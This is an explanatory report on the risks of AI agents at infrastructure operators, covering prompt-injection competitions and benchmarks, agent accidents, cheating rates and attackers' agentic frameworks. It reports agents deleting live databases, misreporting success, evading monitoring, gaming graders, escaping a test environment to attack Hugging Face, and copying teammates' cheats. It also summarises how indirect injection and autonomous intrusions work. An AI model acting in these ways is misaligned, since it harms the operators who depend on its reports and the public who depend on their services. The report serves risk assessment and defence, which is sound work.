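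Most published experiments measure only one part of that chain, whether the model follows the attacker's instructions. CAISI's January 2025 evaluation used AgentDojo, an open-source test from ETH Zurich that simulates an office, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. In each scenario, the agent had a legitimate task and came across data containing an instruction to do something else. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to such attacks.

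The strongest known attack on one model succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for that model, developing them on one set of office tasks and measuring them on another. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three test environments. In a separate test of five malicious tasks, average success rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% over 25 attempts. The model and the percentages are long out of date, but the gap between 11% and 81% shows that scores based on old attacks can understate an agent's vulnerability.

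*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attack attempts against 22 models, more than 62,000 of which succeeded. Indirect attacks succeeded more often than direct ones. When the goal was to breach confidentiality, the success rates were 29.8% for indirect attacks and 7.8% for direct attacks.

Dziemian and colleagues analysed a competition that concentrated on indirect attacks. The security company Gray Swan ran it with support from AI companies and the US and UK government institutes. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid this from the user in its final answer. Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude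 Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

Those percentages include the failed drafts that attackers tried before finding a working attack. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the models they had beaten, those on the Claude and GPT models worked at least half the time. An attacker who can practise on the same model before sending the supplier notice may therefore do much better than 0.5%. Practising on a different model may also be enough, since attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. However, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that attacks on weaker models were much less likely to work on stronger ones. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, which suggests that a single attack could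 be adapted for use against many operators that share a model.

Newer models resist these attacks better, but the size of the improvement depends on the test. Gray Swan turned 1,804 attacks from its competitions into a benchmark, and Anthropic published the results in September 2026. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on 40 coding tasks, then gave it 200 attempts at each of those tasks. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models, many of them small or older. *AutoRedClaw* included 30 ordinary injection cases for two coding agents. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) hid instructions in synthetic compliance documents, which makes it the closest of these tests to the poisoned supplier notice.

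| Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, known attacks, up to 15 attempts | Claude Fable 5.1: 1.0%. Best rival, Gemini 3.7 Flash: 9.2%. Most other rivals: 24% to 53% |
| Anthropic, trained attacker, per attempt | Claude Fable 5.1: 57% |
| *INFUSE* | Average: 19.6%. Claude Haiku 4.5: 8.4%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: 41.9% |
| *AutoRedClaw*, coding agents | OpenAI's Codex: 23.3%. Claude Code: 16.7% |
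| *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | Claude Sonnet 5: 10.7%. GPT-4o: 55.8%. Qwen2.5-7B: 89.7% |

Both of Anthropic's results are for a model without its extra safeguards against injection. Every successful attack behind the 57% figure came after a separate safety filter had passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. None succeeded in the 2,826 cases that Fable 5.1 handled itself. An operator that chooses an agent for its resistant model should therefore ask which other models may answer in its place. Anthropic also considers this test much easier for the attacker than real conditions.

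In OpenAI's tests, the main GPT-5.6 model failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, while indirect attacks succeeded against the three versions 2.9% to 3.8% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded against the main version within 15 attempts 20% of the time, as Schneier reported in July. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and describes it as significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios, a claim that covers more than resistance to injection.

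Scores also go out of date quickly. Attackers beat Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time in July and 4.8% of the time in September. Between those tests, Anthropic's comparison gained 670 attacks and nine scenarios, and the test set-up changed slightly. Better attackers can change scores even more. OpenAI found that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, beat the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

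### From office tasks to infrastructure

Dziemian and colleagues studied scenarios in shopping, healthcare, finance, software and home automation. The published example closest to machinery is an attempt to open a garage door. But a model at a pumping station would process a supplier notice as text, just as it would an email. Attacks carried over between quite different office tasks, so they probably also work in maintenance documents. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* provides some evidence that they do.

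The percentages are much harder to transfer to real attacks. Competitors could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. An outsider writing to a water utility would usually have to guess both, and repeated attempts could expose the attack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as real-world frequencies. They also point out that even low rates matter because agents may process thousands of outside documents a day. How much they matter depends on how many of those documents are malicious, since the rates apply only to attacks.

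Some differences between the competition and real use favour the attacker. Competitors had one turn, while a real campaign can build up false information over weeks. An operator may also use a weaker model than the ones that lead the benchmarks, such as a small open model run on its own servers to keep data private. The agent's type of access also matters. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time when the agent viewed and clicked on a screen, and 0.0% when it called tools directly. Many remote-access programs present an agent with that kind of screen.

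The tests suggest that a capable attacker has a realistic chance of getting some deployed agents to take a wrong action, though that chance varies greatly with the model and the set-up. They do not measure how often such an action would affect equipment such as a pump, which depends mostly on permissions and plant design.

### Has it happened?

Neither the Five Eyes guide nor CAISI's publications on hijacking describe a confirmed case at an infrastructure operator or public body. The guide's scenarios are hypothetical, and CAISI's results come from simulations. Dziemian and colleagues cite several researchers who have shown that injection works against commercial products, but these were demonstrations, not attacks on utilities.

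The closest report is PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, which repeats a claim by the security vendor Obsidian that a prompt injection caused a Fortune 500 financial firm's customer-service agent to leak account data for weeks, leading to millions of dollars in fines. The report does not name the firm, and Obsidian has a commercial interest in the story, so this is an unconfirmed lead.

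The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because hijackings are hard to detect. A hijacked agent works under its own account and can give its user a normal-looking report. Operators may also be reluctant to publicise an attack. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public contest that Gray Swan is running, which offers rewards for indirect injections that work against production agent systems. The contest may provide better evidence about deployed products.

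## What can go wrong when nobody is attacking?

Accidents with deployed agents are much better documented than hijackings. Since December 2025, agents have reportedly deleted live databases, a finished television season and a tool that cloud customers use to track their spending. A mistaken agent can take the same wrong action as a hijacked one, under the same account. Permissions therefore limit the damage in both cases, but even a filter that removed every malicious email would not prevent mistakes.

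### Four kinds of failure

An agent may misread its instructions. In the Five Eyes guide, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call this a common risk when a task is ambiguous or poorly defined. Suppose a supervisor asks an agent to clear the alarms at a pumping station before an inspection, meaning that it should find the faults and arrange repairs. The agent instead silences every alarm by marking it as acknowledged. It had no false information, and could have avoided the mistake by asking the supervisor what the instruction meant.

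An agent makes a confident factual error when it gets a clear request but acts on something untrue. A language model produces plausible text whether or not it has evidence, so an invented part number looks like a real one. An agent can also choose the right procedure and apply it to the wrong pump. Asking the agent whether it is sure may not help, because the answer comes from the same model. A better test is to compare its claim with an independent record, such as the manufacturer's catalogue.

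Specification gaming means meeting the letter of a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In the guide's example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require reboots. This makes the system easier to break into, but the problem is hard to notice because the uptime figure the operator watches improves. NIST traces specification gaming to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for results. Unless they design the training tasks carefully, the model can learn an unintended way to earn the reward. Researchers call this "reward hacking", a term they also use when an agent cheats on a graded task.

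Errors can also spread between agents. The guide describes a system in which separate agents plan, retrieve information and carry out tasks. A small flaw in the coordinating software makes them replan repeatedly and hand each other unclear subtasks until they strain the system's resources. Parts of the system fail, some agents produce invented outputs, and downstream agents accept these as true. An agent then picks a malicious or misconfigured tool, but the earlier failures don't require an attacker. At a water utility, an agent that cannot reach a tank's level sensor might report a plausible level instead. A scheduling agent that is working correctly could then trust the report and cancel the night's pumping.

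### How small errors add up

Long tasks turn a low error rate per step into a high error rate per task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it finishes a 100-step task without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
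| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The Princeton researchers who wrote to CAISI say critical infrastructure needs at least 99.9% reliability. If they meant reliability per step, an agent that is 99.9% reliable would still make an error in about one in ten 100-step tasks.

Checking helps a great deal if it happens during the task. Without checks, an agent that makes an error on 1% of steps finishes 37% of 100-step tasks correctly. Suppose a check after each step catches 90% of errors, and the agent always gets the second attempt right. The error rate per step then falls to 0.1%, and the agent finishes 90% of the tasks correctly. If the check catches only half the errors, the agent finishes 61% correctly. A single check at the end takes less work and may be enough for a draft report, but it comes too late for actions that can't be undone, such as a pumping schedule that has been running all night.

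Errors are often correlated, because one wrong assumption can spoil many steps. In an extreme case, an agent doing 100-step tasks misreads the request in one task out of 100 and gets every step of that task wrong, but otherwise makes no errors. Each step still has a 99% chance of being right, and the average is still one error per task, but 99% of tasks finish without an error. If half of each step's risk comes from such a shared cause and half is independent, about 60% of tasks finish without an error.

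An early error can also make later ones more likely, as when an agent keeps building on a false reading. If the agent is 99% reliable at each step until its first error, this doesn't change the 37% chance of an error-free run, because the effect begins only after an error, but the runs that fail will contain more errors.

A check is weaker when it is likely to make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. A second agent that runs on the same model may misread a request in the same way and approve every step. A flow meter is a better check on an agent that controls pumps, because it measures how much water is pumped, however the agents interpreted the request.

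The calculation overstates the risk of failure because it counts every error as a failure, while many errors are harmless and an agent may correct some of its own. It still explains why an agent that performs well in a five-minute demonstration may be unreliable over a whole shift.

### Accidents with deployed agents

The best-known case involving a large infrastructure company is also the most disputed. In December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had a service interruption that the *Financial Times* later linked to Kiro, the company's AI coding tool. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, the tool decided to delete and recreate a system that customers used, and the outage lasted 13 hours.

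Amazon rejects this account and blames "user error", specifically a misconfigured role that gave too much access. It argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The company calls the event extremely limited. It affected only Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer inquired about it.

The two accounts are compatible. The role may have been too broad, and the tool may also have taken a drastic step within it. Amazon is right that tighter access would have prevented the deletion. But a conventional script deletes a system only if somebody has written that step into it, so broad access is riskier when an agent chooses the steps. Ordinary automation can also do far more damage. A 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025, which took many companies' services offline, including ChatGPT, was much more severe,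 according to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Amazon blamed that outage on a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental businesses, lost its live database in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and its backups with a single command in nine seconds. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* adds that the agent had come across mismatched login details and "fixed" them by deleting a storage volume. The volume held both the live data and the recent backups. The agent used an access token it had found, and staff hadn't realised that the token allowed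 it to delete volumes. PocketOS eventually got the data back.

Crane also published what he called the agent's written confession, which lists the safety rules it had broken. The Verge advises some scepticism about details from the chatbot. A model asked to explain its actions generates a plausible explanation that may not match what happened, so investigators need logs from the systems it used.

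Some other cases rest on thinner reporting:

- In July 2026, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test copy and destroyed it. It had unrestricted rights, and backups restored only part of the data, as Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*.
- In September, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*.
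- In October, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* puts the loss at months of work.

Specification gaming has harmed an outside company too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, in an environment that should have been offline. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, they escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to pass the test. About 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its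 involvement five days later.

For infrastructure, these accidents are most useful as evidence about access and recovery. Capable agents sometimes take destructive actions that nobody asked for, and they act too fast for a person to intervene. How much the owner recovered depended on where the backups were, and damaged machinery can't be restored from a backup. The evidence is indirect, because none of the accidents involved a pump, a breaker or a patient. AWS belongs to a critical sector, but Cost Explorer is far from a vital service.

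### How common are accidents?

Collections of incidents show what can go wrong better than how often it does. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 reports that users posted on public websites. An AI classifier labelled 622 of them as destructive actions. It rated 121 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and 79% as negligible or minor. Only 217 reports involved reward hacking, compared with 1,566 about "overeagerness". Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about a disaster than about a routine success. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but Cyera sells software for controlling agents. Calculating a failure rate from either collection would require knowing how many jobs agents completed safely.

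For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), Zhang and colleagues at Transluce, an AI research organisation, examined 8,600 real coding sessions. They found severe cases of misrepresenting success in around 2% of sessions, and severe cases of evading monitoring also in around 2%. In one session, an agent removed a test that it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete. Other agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

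Overstating success 2% of the time may be tolerable in software, where another test or programmer can catch the problem, but it would be worrying in maintenance records. If a utility's agents closed 50 jobs a day and overstated their success at that rate, they would add about one false entry to the records every day. The next agent to plan work on the equipment in that entry would start from false information.

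### How often agents cheat in tests

In December 2026, Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9.1-gigabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. A utility's agent could similarly delete shared sensor archives that another team was using.

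| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates have large margins of error. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so the order of neighbouring models is unreliable, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers but pays for the public ones itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest.

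A model that resists hijacking may still misbehave when nobody is attacking. Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection in Gray Swan's tests, but the Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs. The open-weight models, which operators can run on their own servers, cheated more often than the leading closed ones.

Cheating rates also depend heavily on the task. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one set of tasks, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026). The model used elaborate methods to steal the grading criteria from the testing software. The UK AISI found cheating in hacking tests without prompting any model to cheat. It treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

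*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests shortcuts closer to the ones that would worry a plant manager. Thaman gave 13 models multi-step tasks in which they could skip a verification step, infer the answer from nearby data or tamper with the function that checked their work. Some tasks were chained together to simulate longer jobs. At least one Claude model never took a shortcut, so giving a model tools and a goal does not inevitably lead to cheating.

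### How cheating spreads between agents

How an agent behaves alone can be a poor guide to how it behaves in a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which agents solved programming problems with a faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions prohibited any trick to pass the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit code that failed or report the fault.

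Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of everyone's work, which marked code as "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence explaining how code was accepted. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents with an empty record and without the sentence.

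Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of agents who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not fully prevent this. An AI reviewer approved only one cheat out of 172, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. A system that relies on catching bad work one item at a time is vulnerable to this because rejected work can still serve as an example.

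Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82% when the record had already marked it as accepted.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network was set up to cheat in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, seeing a cheat accepted raised the rate of cheating on a new problem in the same conversation from 32% to 70%. The effect largely disappeared when a new agent took over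 with only the first agent's notes.

The results here also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. Vaid cites another study, by Hu and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so which models cheat most may depend on the setting.

No permitted solution could pass in these experiments, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The results show that cheating can spread quickly once it starts, but not how often it would start among agents doing ordinary work. Both matter to infrastructure operators, because maintenance software is also a shared record that marks work as complete. If one agent closes an inspection by copying last month's readings and the system accepts it, other agents may conclude that this is how to close inspections.

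### From software tests to pumps and grids

The mechanism behind specification gaming should carry over to infrastructure, because operators also judge work by imperfect measures such as uptime, overtime and the number of open jobs. An agent that must keep a chlorine reading within limits could recalibrate the sensor until the reading looks right instead of correcting the dose. The software tests show that some current models take such shortcuts often and others rarely, but not how often any of them would do so at a treatment works.

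The rate there could be lower, because a water utility's agent may have no access to the flow meter's settings, while a coding agent can often read and edit the tests used to grade it. It could also be higher, because a skipped inspection may go unnoticed until a bearing seizes months later, while a failed software test appears within seconds. Operators would then have fewer chances to notice the behavior before other agents copied it.

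A simulated plant or grid can provide more direct evidence than a coding task. The simulator records the actual chlorine level in the water, so testers can compare it with the figure the agent reports. They can also run the agent through thousands of steps, count its errors and see whether they cluster. Such a test is only as reliable as the simulation, which may leave out stuck valves, mislabelled pumps and technicians' improvised repairs. Engineers would still need to analyse the hazards of the physical process separately.

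The Five Eyes guide warns that agents may also behave differently when they are being tested. A simulation can show that an agent is capable of overflowing a tank, but a week of perfect operation doesn't prove that it won't, because the agent may have recognised the simulation or may not have encountered a fault that would make it fail.

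## How do attackers' own agents change the threat to infrastructure?

Attackers can also use their own AI agents, even against operators that use no AI. For example, an agent running on a criminal's server can disable the billing system of a water company that plans its repairs on paper. Limits on the operator's own agents don't prevent this, because the attacker chooses their agent's goal and tools, and the agent gains access by breaking in.

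Security agencies use the term agentic offensive framework (AOF) for software that uses AI agents to automate stages of a cyberattack. Many began as tools for security teams that test an organisation's defences by attacking them.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 30 November 2026, CISA reported that it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving agentic offensive frameworks at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. According to CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), the frameworks let attackers work faster, target more organisations and try more routes into each one, but attackers still use the same techniques and exploit the same weaknesses.

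Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected, so "numerous" could mean a dozen or several hundred. The Treasury, the FBI and many other US bodies disclosed breaches in the same weeks, but Greig does not attribute these to AOFs, so counting them would not show how many agencies were affected.

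The FBI warned that one framework, ARTEX, lets people with minimal technical expertise attack several targets at once. Microsoft has evidence that prominent Chinese state-backed groups now use it. Google found another framework, Cairn, in intrusions at US aerospace companies. Canada's cyber centre dealt with incidents in which attackers took less than three hours to go from choosing a target to holding privileged access to the target's cloud systems.

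The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses that attackers exploited, and judged that established good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. Amazon, however, reported that Chinese hackers who broke into several Asian universities had allegedly used Cairn to discover a previously unknown flaw. Good practice can limit the damage from such a flaw, but defenders can't patch it until a fix is available.

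Attackers took up agents quickly. In September, only forward-leaning attackers were starting to move from simple prompts to agents, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026). By mid-November, the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a growing move to autonomous multi-agent systems. Arghire's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (2026) reports that both state-backed groups and criminals are making this move.

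The extra harm the frameworks have caused is harder to measure. Incident-response firms told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier, but that figure covers all breaches, with or without AI. Investigators must also work out which tools an intruder used. The NCSC describes current frameworks as noisy and therefore easy to detect, so the known cases may leave out quieter attackers. It warns that future frameworks may be stealthier.

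### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, a year before CISA's alert, Anthropic disclosed what it called the first reported cyber-espionage campaign run largely by AI. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people intervened at perhaps four to six decision points per target. The group succeeded in a small number of cases.

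Several security researchers doubted the account. Anthropic had not published the technical traces that other defenders would need to check the account or look for the same intruders. It also corrected its report, which at first claimed thousands of requests per second when the real rate was often several per second. The share of work is also hard to interpret, because people chose the targets and approved the important steps, which may take little time but matter a great deal.

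Anthropic itself reported that Claude often exaggerated its results, claiming to have obtained logins that didn't work and presenting public information as a secret discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its work, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The reports of autumn 2026 make it far easier to believe that state hackers delegate much of an intrusion to AI, but they don't confirm the 80% to 90% figure.

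### Tests on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack simulated networks, called "cyber ranges", without human help. The models' results have improved quickly.

| Range | What it simulates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network | Anthropic's Claude Mythos: first model to complete it, in April 2026, and 6 of 10 attempts by May |
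| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | Claude Mythos: about 3 of 10 attempts, by May |
| Zero Energy | A company network with strong security and no planted way in | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12. GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11. GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

Cooling Tower is the cyber range most relevant to infrastructure, but the evidence from it is limited. Claude Mythos was the first frontier model to complete it, according to *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, a secondary account. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The result is also more than six months old, and newer models may do better.

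The Zero Energy results, from December 2026, are much clearer. Despite its name, the range simulates a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research, not a power company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range's designers did not deliberately include a route to compromise, so the models had to find their own. They started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

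GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs of a UK cyber test (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). A model with a true success rate of 78% would have only a 5% chance of doing so. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated fault stopped the last one (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*). The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

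Several features of the test made the attack easier than it would be in reality. AISI had disabled the safeguards meant to stop the models from hacking. The range had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored login details. An unintended router misconfiguration let the model reach internal services without first breaking into the outer computers.

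Other features may have made the attack harder. The network was small and tidy, with no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that intruders often exploit. AISI also noted that larger budgets or human guidance could improve the results. Zero Energy therefore shows that a model can break into a well-built network when nobody intervenes, but not how often it would get past an alert security team, which might notice something during the 15 hours.

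### Why small operators are more exposed

Many infrastructure operators don't have such a team. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) quotes Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens as saying that a rural hospital or water utility may have a handful of IT staff and nobody watching alerts overnight. ColorTokens sells security products, but few people in the industry would dispute his point.

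A fast attack can be over before an organisation with few security staff notices it. If a hospital's only security analyst works nine to five on weekdays, a three-hour intrusion that starts at a random time has a 67% chance of beginning and ending while the analyst is away. Attackers can also choose to start on a Friday night. A three-day intrusion must overlap with working hours, because the longest gap, from Friday evening to Monday morning, is 64 hours.

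Lower costs also make small organisations worth attacking. Suppose a ransomware gang has a 10% chance of extorting $20,000 from a small water utility, so an attempt brings in $2,000 on average. If each attempt takes $5,000 of a skilled hacker's time, the gang will look for a richer victim. If an agent can do the work for a few hundred dollars, the utility becomes a target, even though its security hasn't changed.

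These amounts are invented, and criminals cannot simply buy the models without safeguards that AISI tested. But according to the NCSC, attackers combine the frameworks with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. They may not need the best model for the weaknesses they usually look for, such as a forgotten, exposed key. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed logins.

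### From the office network to the equipment

An intruder who controls a utility's office network still has to reach the systems that control its pumps. In a well-designed utility, a firewall separates these systems from the office network, and engineers cross it through a dedicated computer with its own login. An intruder who gets across still has to find a harmful command and get it past the plant's protections and staff, just as someone who hijacks the utility's own agent would.

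The hackers who caused blackouts in Ukraine in 2015 had been inside the power companies' office networks for months. They stole logins for the remote connection to the control systems, then opened circuit breakers through the operators' screens. Crews restored power within hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

AI agents could shorten the months of preparation, but probably by less than they shorten an intrusion into an office network. They do best when they can tell immediately whether an attempt has worked. In Zero Energy, for example, the goal was to recover one administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. But at a pumping station, an intruder may not know whether a command did any damage, because a safety device may have blocked it or a technician may have switched the pump to manual control. Each failed attempt could also trip an alarm.

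An attacker who practised on a simulation would avoid some of these problems. Anthropic and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude to reproduce cyberattacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, in far less time than a human expert would need. Their purpose was defensive, but an attacker could use the same approach. The attacker would need an accurate model of the target plant, which utilities rarely publish.

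Evidence that AI-assisted intruders have reached OT is scarce. CISA did not say whether any of its incidents went beyond office systems. In the closest case, an intruder used Claude in January 2026 to help break into the water utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. The industrial security company Dragos found that the model identified a server linked to the utility's industrial systems as a valuable target and tried to log in with likely passwords. The attempts failed, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder reached the controls.

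Some hostile groups already have the motive to damage equipment and may lack only the skill, which AI could partly supply. In spring 2025, pro-Russian hackers tried and failed to disable a thermal power plant in western Sweden, according to the SANS Institute, a security training company. SANS does not mention any use of AI.

An attack on ordinary IT can stop a service, as the Colonial Pipeline shutdown showed. In June 2024, ransomware crippled Synnovis, a company that processes blood tests for London hospitals, and one hospital trust later confirmed that the resulting delay had contributed to a patient's death. No AI agent was involved, but an agent that can take over an office network could cause the same kind of delay.

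In November 2026, the NCSC forecast in *Cyber chief* (2026) that the UK would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. CISA has already seen such attacks on American infrastructure organisations, so by that measure the forecast is late. The forecast is more useful as a warning about attacks that disrupt essential services, which neither agency has publicly linked to an AOF.

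### Do attackers gain more than defenders?

In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), its chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, argues that AI agents help attackers more than defenders for now. He starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' are political. An attacker's agent can check whether a break-in worked and try again if it didn't. A defender often has no clear sign of success and works on live systems that people need. A faulty patch or firewall rule can cause the outage it was meant to prevent, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. Chismon adds that a company's board can't hold an attacker to account in the same way.

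This argument is especially strong for infrastructure. An attacker whose agent crashes a water utility's server by mistake loses one opportunity, but customers may lose their water if the utility's own defensive agent makes the same mistake.

Defenders can use the same models first. A utility knows how its own network is built, and can let an agent search it for weaknesses and fix them before an attacker finds them. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which presents joint work with the NCSC, lists faster detection and automated response as further benefits, and suggests that organisations that prepare now can keep an advantage. The British government plans to test this idea on a large scale. According to Computer Weekly, the NCSC envisages "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that defend against them, possibly without human intervention. However, the NCSC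 does not think defensive agents are ready to be relied on.

A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, predicts instead that if both sides have comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage will shift to areas where people still add value, such as insider threats and operations against physical systems. That would increase the risk to infrastructure operators, because the most skilled attackers would have more reason to concentrate on equipment.

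The recent evidence supports Chismon's view, at least for poorly staffed operators in the short term. Defenders seemed to have the advantage in late September 2026, when software makers were issuing patches at record rates and nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC reported its marked rise, and some incident-response firms were turning victims away. Patches help only the organisations that install them, and small utilities are often slow to do so. A large bank that can afford to run defensive agents around the clock may already be better off than before.

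The number of breaches cannot settle the matter by itself. If attackers make three times as many attempts and breaches rise by half, defenders are stopping a larger share of attacks, because the success rate per attempt has halved. The public still suffers 50% more breaches. An answer would require figures that governments don't yet publish:

- how many attacks each sector faces, how many succeed, and how many interrupt a service
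- how long attackers take to exploit a newly disclosed flaw, and how long operators take to fix it
- how often models complete ranges such as Zero Energy and Cooling Tower when people or defensive agents are trying to stop them
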